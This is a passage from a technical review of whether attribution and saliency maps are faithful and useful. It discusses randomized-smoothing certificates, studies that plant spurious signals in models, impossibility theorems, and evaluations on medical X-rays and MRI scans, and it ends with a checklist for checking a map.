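The accuracy figures need care because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped every run when the training loss reached a fixed threshold, so the networks are not fully trained. The ordinary ResNet-18 of Bhusal and colleagues reached 96.3% on the same ten classes, and adversarial training reduced that by a quarter, whereas in Mehrpanah and colleagues' results it appears not to reduce accuracy at all. The table supports the claim that the learning rate strongly affects stability, but it is much weaker evidence that fully trained networks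 can become more stable without losing accuracy. The comparison also does not test faithfulness. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained every network from scratch on small datasets, so whether the effect holds for large pretrained models remains an open question.

### Why attention maps often do not benefit

For transformers, many people use the attention weights as the map instead of the gradient. These weights come from a softmax, which turns a score sᵢ for each token into a share:

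Aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Large learning rates tend to enlarge the matrices that produce the attention scores, which makes the attention shares more extreme. For example, two tokens with scores of (0.1, 0) get shares of (0.52, 0.48). If a small change in the image swaps the scores, the attention map moves by a Euclidean distance of only 0.07. If the scores are 30 times larger, the same swap moves the shares from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.95), a distance of 1.28.

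Mehrpanah and colleagues express this through entropy, which is low when a few tokens receive nearly all the attention. They prove that the lower the entropy a layer can reach, the further its attention map can move. This is only an upper limit, so a sharp attention map can still be stable. In their example pictures, softmax attention maps changed less after an attack with the large learning rate than with the moderate one.

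Raising the softmax temperature would make the maps more stable by evening out the shares, but users learn nothing from a map that gives every token the same share. When the researchers replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1, the large learning rate did make attention maps more stable. The gain depended heavily on the activation function, and developers cannot reuse pretrained weights with the replacement. The researchers present it as a test of their explanation rather than a finished remedy.

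### Certificates for a given image

A certificate proves that no change to the image up to a stated size can alter a given property of the map. The main technique is randomized smoothing, which only requires computing maps for noisy copies of the image.

For each noisy copy, mark the pixels whose scores are in the top K%. Let p be the share of copies in which a particular pixel is marked. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the two clouds overlap so much that p cannot change abruptly. With Gaussian noise of width σ, the new share is at least

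Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. This holds for any network and any explanation method.

Levine and colleagues used the idea in 2019 to certify how many of a map's top pixels must stay at the top. Suppose σ = 0.3 and ‖δ‖ is at most 0.03. If the 8th-ranked pixel has a share of 0.60, it cannot fall below 0.561, and if the 12th has a share of 0.52, it cannot rise above 0.560. Losing three of the top ten would require a pixel ranked 12th or lower to overtake one of the top eight, which these bounds rule out, so at least eight of the top ten must stay.

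Ordinary SmoothGrad gave useless certificates for two reasons. First, with the usual 50 noisy copies, the sampling error is so large that two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 must differ by 0.79 before one can be sure of their order. Second, a few extreme scores were probably squeezing the others together, since the bounds were still poor when Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies but became useful when the top 1% of scores were capped. Their own method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, avoids this second problem by replacing scores with marks.

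*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* certifies each pixel separately. A pixel counts as important if noise leaves it in the top K% in more than a share τ of copies, and as unimportant if noise leaves it outside in more than τ. Otherwise the method abstains. The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, this distance is 0.15 × 0.674, or 0.10. At that distance, a share of 0.75 can fall no lower than just above one half, so the majority answer for the pixel stays the same. The experiments used 100 copies per image, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

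A radius of 0.10 is very small for an image because it limits the length of δ over all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value can change by at most 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The changes that Ghorbani and colleagues used, 8 steps in every value, would have a length of about 12.2 on a photograph of this size, about 120 times the radius. Certifying against those changes with the same τ would require noise about 18 times as wide as the entire pixel range, which would completely obscure the image.

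The guarantee behind a "certified explanation" also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of the image, so the ordinary map, computed without noise, can still change. It covers whether a pixel is in the top K%, but not its score. A pixel near the threshold could lose its certified status if the certificate were recomputed for the altered image. The network may also classify some of the noisy copies differently, in which case the vote mixes explanations of different predictions.

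The deployed network and its accuracy are unaffected. Faithfulness has to be tested separately, and the paper tests it for 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. When the methods scored individual pixels, almost no pixels could be certified for the gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input or integrated gradients. RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. Deleting the pixels certified as important also reduced the network's confidence fastest for these two methods.

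The paper then arranged four photographs in a grid and checked whether the certified pixels for a class fell on the photograph of that class. The gradient and guided backpropagation had some of the highest certification rates when applied to the network's last spatial layer. But their maps at that layer were nearly constant grid patterns, and they picked out the right photograph no better than chance.

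## Does passing these tests make an explanation useful?

An explanation can depend on the network's weights and stay stable under small changes to the input, but still mislead the person who uses it. In the earlier example of 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (1, 2), gradient times input meets both conditions but ranks x₂ first. This would mislead a user who wants to know which feature most affects the output when changed slightly, because that feature is x₁.

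Randomization and stability tests can rule out an explanation, but they cannot show that it answers a particular question. A more direct approach is to build a known fault into a model and check whether explanations reveal it.

### Planting a fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model's weights, or the input at the time of use. They planted four faults and tested 15 explanation methods, mostly on networks that distinguish birds from dogs.

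| Fault | How they planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo | Most methods gave the background much of the credit |
| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Maps looked much the same with the right and the wrong label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Lost weights | Randomized VGG-16 from the output layer down | Guided backpropagation and its relatives ignored the higher layers |
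| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Maps often looked familiar but ranked the pixels differently |

The first network had learned the backgrounds, since it still gave the label that went with the background 97% of the time when there was no animal in the picture. An ideal map would therefore assign all the credit to the background. Thirteen of the methods had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70 with this ideal map, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

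All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a second reference, the ideal map weighted by each method's own map of the empty background. This reference is lenient because a method that draws the same edges in any background would match it well.

A visual check can be misleading when a network is given unfamiliar inputs. For pictures of clothing, the gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 but a rank correlation of only 0.001.

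Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

Testers gave a sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three explanation methods. They gave the model trained on wrong labels median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but they rejected it mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting models with lost weights and models given unfamiliar inputs.

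The model that relied on the background scored 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Maps should matter most for this fault, since such a model can predict correctly as long as the backgrounds match. Dog breeds are also easy for the testers to judge. People who cannot judge the predictions themselves might rely more on the maps.

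### When the user does not know what to look for

The experimenters knew which background to look for, but someone inspecting a new model usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

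To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to the signal, the network counted as faulty. A network counted as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals. The table gives the average SSIM for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
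|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps for images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. The first row suggests that a map can confirm a user's suspicion that the network relies on a tag, but the second row weakens this considerably, because the maps also highlight the tag when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

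Someone who suspects nothing will mostly look at images without the tag, so the maps will have no tag to highlight. On these images, the two networks' guided backpropagation maps were fairly similar. Their gradient maps differed more, but a user who has only the faulty network cannot compare them. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. One, called TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. The other lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

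A follow-up study included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were warned in advance that the model might rely on false signals. Without an explanation, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 out of 5, both for people who had the warning and for those who didn't. SmoothGrad and the influential training images lowered it to 3 in both groups. TCAV lowered it to 3 for people without the warning and to 2 for people with it, the only case in which participants rejected the model.

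The drop from 4 to 3 shows some effect, but a neutral rating would probably not stop a hospital from using the model. The normal model also received a 3 when the explanations were influential training images, so that method's ratings did not distinguish the two models.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some explanation methods may detect unknown false signals. However, it evaluates the methods with a numerical score, which does not show that a person would notice the difference in a map.

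Editing a text can also supply a known answer to check an explanation against. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) explained how internal features of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, contribute to judging film reviews. They added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, or deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, and checked whether the attributions picked out the features that had changed. A changed feature outranked an unchanged one about 79% of the time after additions but only 52% after deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

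Attributions from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input also correlated much more strongly with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the size of the measured effects of altering the features (0.20 to 0.28). Methods may therefore agree because they share the same error.

### A proof that attributions can fail

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, gave a mathematical reason to expect such failures. The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It makes three assumptions:

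- The method is complete, so its scores sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. For a model f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), these two properties leave only one possible score for each feature:

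Eᵢ(x) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ)

SHAP usually replaces the last term with an average over reference data. In either case, the score depends on the value of gᵢ at the input but not on its slope there.

Consider two models with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A is g(x) = x. Model B is g(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both attributions are 1. But increasing x slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

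A user who sees only the score of 1 has to draw the same conclusion about both models. Concluding that the output will rise is right for A but wrong for B, and the opposite conclusion is wrong for A instead, so the user does no better than guessing at random. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions can fail in this way for several common tasks: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features, and telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

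The attribution is still true despite the theorem, since moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 in both models. The theorem proves only that suitable models exist, so it does not establish how often users of trained networks will be misled.

They avoid the problem by defining the task exactly and then querying the model. To find out what a small increase does, one can evaluate both models at x = 1.01. Model A returns 1.01 and model B returns 0.98, which answers the question. With many features, one can try 100 random small changes and count how often the output rises. This estimates the true share to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features.

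The experiments with the hospital tag had already relied on this approach. The researchers determined which networks used the tag by adding it and recording the prediction, rather than by consulting a map.

### Replies and extensions

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem is unsurprising because it only shows that a linear description cannot capture a complex model. But the failure above can occur in a model with just one feature and two ReLU units. *Sum-of-Parts* separately proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and recommends scoring groups of features instead. It also criticises the impossibility theorems for offering no clear way forward, but this criticism overlooks the advice to query the model.

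Another response is to design a method that does not meet the theorem's assumptions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, learns scores that only compare parts of the model with one another. Adding the same number to every score does not change these comparisons, so the scores cannot be complete. They are also not linear. The theorem therefore does not apply, but that alone does not show that users can answer their questions with the scores.

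The plain gradient is not complete either, and it would distinguish models A and B, but it has a related limit. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could classify a random sample of other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. The paper proves that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative for sufficiently simple models, such as functions with small gradients and curvature or trees of limited depth.

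For example, suppose a classifier answers "yes" when f is positive, f(1) = 0.2, and the explanation gives the slope at x = 1, which is 1. If f can bend arbitrarily sharply, f(1.1) could be anything. But suppose the user knows that the slope is never steeper than 3 and changes by at most 1 per unit of x. Without the explanation, f(1.1) could lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.5. With it, the range narrows to between 0.295 and 0.305, so the classifier must answer "yes" at x = 1.1.

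This gives smoother networks an advantage besides stable maps, because a gradient describes more of their behaviour. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave the consequences for image classifiers to later work.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

If the task is to understand a model's behaviour in general, one can test whether the explanations allow someone to predict it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a score in September 2026. They build a predictor from the explanations alone:

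g(x) = a + Σⱼ cⱼ(xⱼ)

Here a is a constant and cⱼ is a curve that shows the effect of feature j at each of its values. For SHAP and LIME, they divide each feature's values into 20 bins and average the attributions in each bin. The score is the share of the variation in the model's output that g reproduces on new data. They set every curve's weight to 1 instead of fitting it, so that a flexible predictor cannot make up for a poor explanation.

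The experiments covered 13 real and 9 synthetic tabular datasets and four kinds of model. SHAP did best on the real data, where features depend on one another. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value, did slightly better when features were independent.

They also deliberately damaged explanations to test which existing quality measures would detect the damage. Infidelity, the faithfulness measure of Yeh and colleagues, did not detect that an explanation's scores had been shuffled. Two measures that reward concentrating the credit on few features rated the damaged explanations better than the intact ones.

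The new score has its own limitation, since it can be zero even when every local explanation is correct. Suppose the model is f(x) = x₁x₂ and each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. SHAP gives (½, ½) at (1, 1) and (−½, −½) at (1, −1), which is exact at both points. The attributions for x₁ = 1 are then ½ and −½, which average to zero. Every curve is flat, so the score is zero. The score therefore measures how well the explanations combine into an additive summary. It is also hard to apply to photographs, because the same pixel shows a different part of the scene in each image.

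### Medical images

Many medical studies use attribution maps to show where a disease is. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung or pneumonia. It compared the maps with regions marked on the images, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match.

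| Source of the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all marked regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row shows results for a single map applied to every patient, made without looking at the patient's X-ray. On pneumonia, this map beat every method except XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels. On collapsed lungs, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the fixed map. A map that often falls on the diseased area may therefore reflect only where the disease usually occurs.

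Passing the weight randomization test was not associated with locating the disease well. To pass, a method's maps had to change at least as much as maps of two different patients typically differ, which is a sensible threshold. XRAI located the disease best but failed because its maps for a fully random network stayed too similar to the originals. Grad-CAM passed, as it had in the team's shorter study, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020).

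Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design. For collapsed lungs, the SSIM ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. They count low values as a weakness, but two equally accurate networks may rely on different pixels, and faithful maps should then differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

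A map can also explain a classifier faithfully without locating the disease. If a network recognises treated patients by the drain in their chest, a faithful map highlights the drain and scores badly for location. When the goal is to locate the disease, it makes sense to follow Arun and colleagues' advice and train a network to do that.

Tests of faithfulness avoid this confusion, but their results depend on how the experimenter runs them. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026) examined maps for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They removed the highest-scoring patches first and measured the average confidence that remained, so lower values are better.

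| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Patches hidden from the attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The methods look no better than chance when image patches are replaced with black. The black value lay far outside the normal range of the scans, so the black patches probably disturbed the network wherever they were placed. Hiding patches from the attention layers removes them without adding unusual values, and the methods then clearly beat a random order.

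Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their figures are weaker evidence for this than for the change relative to chance, because the same two methods rank highest in every column and the differences between them are within the margin of error.

The choice of class caused a larger reversal. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, while attention rollout gives the same map for every class. When patches were hidden, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and attention rollout 0.413, with lower scores being better. After Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score rose to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's, so much of its lead had come from information about the class.

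The study tested one network, with 57% accuracy, on 116 scans, so it cannot settle which method is best for breast MRI. It does show that looking at the maps is not enough to judge how faithful they are. In a malignant example, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, although the methods differed considerably in faithfulness.

*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, which introduced this type of network, shows that maps can also fail visibly. In that study, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet, an older kind of network, and found that 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion and none pointed to the lesion's core.

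### What to check before relying on a map

A careful user starts with the question the map has to answer and looks for a direct test of it.

- **Where is the disease?** Compare the maps with regions that doctors have marked, and with the average of those regions. If a network trained to locate the disease does better, use that network.
- **Does the model use a feature I suspect?** Add the feature to some images, remove it from others and record the predictions. A map can suggest what to test, but it may highlight a hospital tag that the model ignores.
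- **Does the model use something I have not thought of?** Ordinary-looking maps are little reassurance. Test the model on images from other hospitals or cameras, where an accidental signal is likely to be missing, and see whether accuracy falls.
- **What would change the decision?** Run the model on the changes a person could actually make. A high score from integrated gradients or SHAP does not show which way to move a feature.
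- **Why this class and not another?** Check that the map changes for a different class and when the later layers are random. Then remove the highlighted regions in at least two ways, and compare the effect with removing random regions of the same size.

For a decision about one patient or applicant, the user should also repeat the explanation with ordinary variations, such as a second scan or a new random seed, and check whether the highlighted region stays the same.
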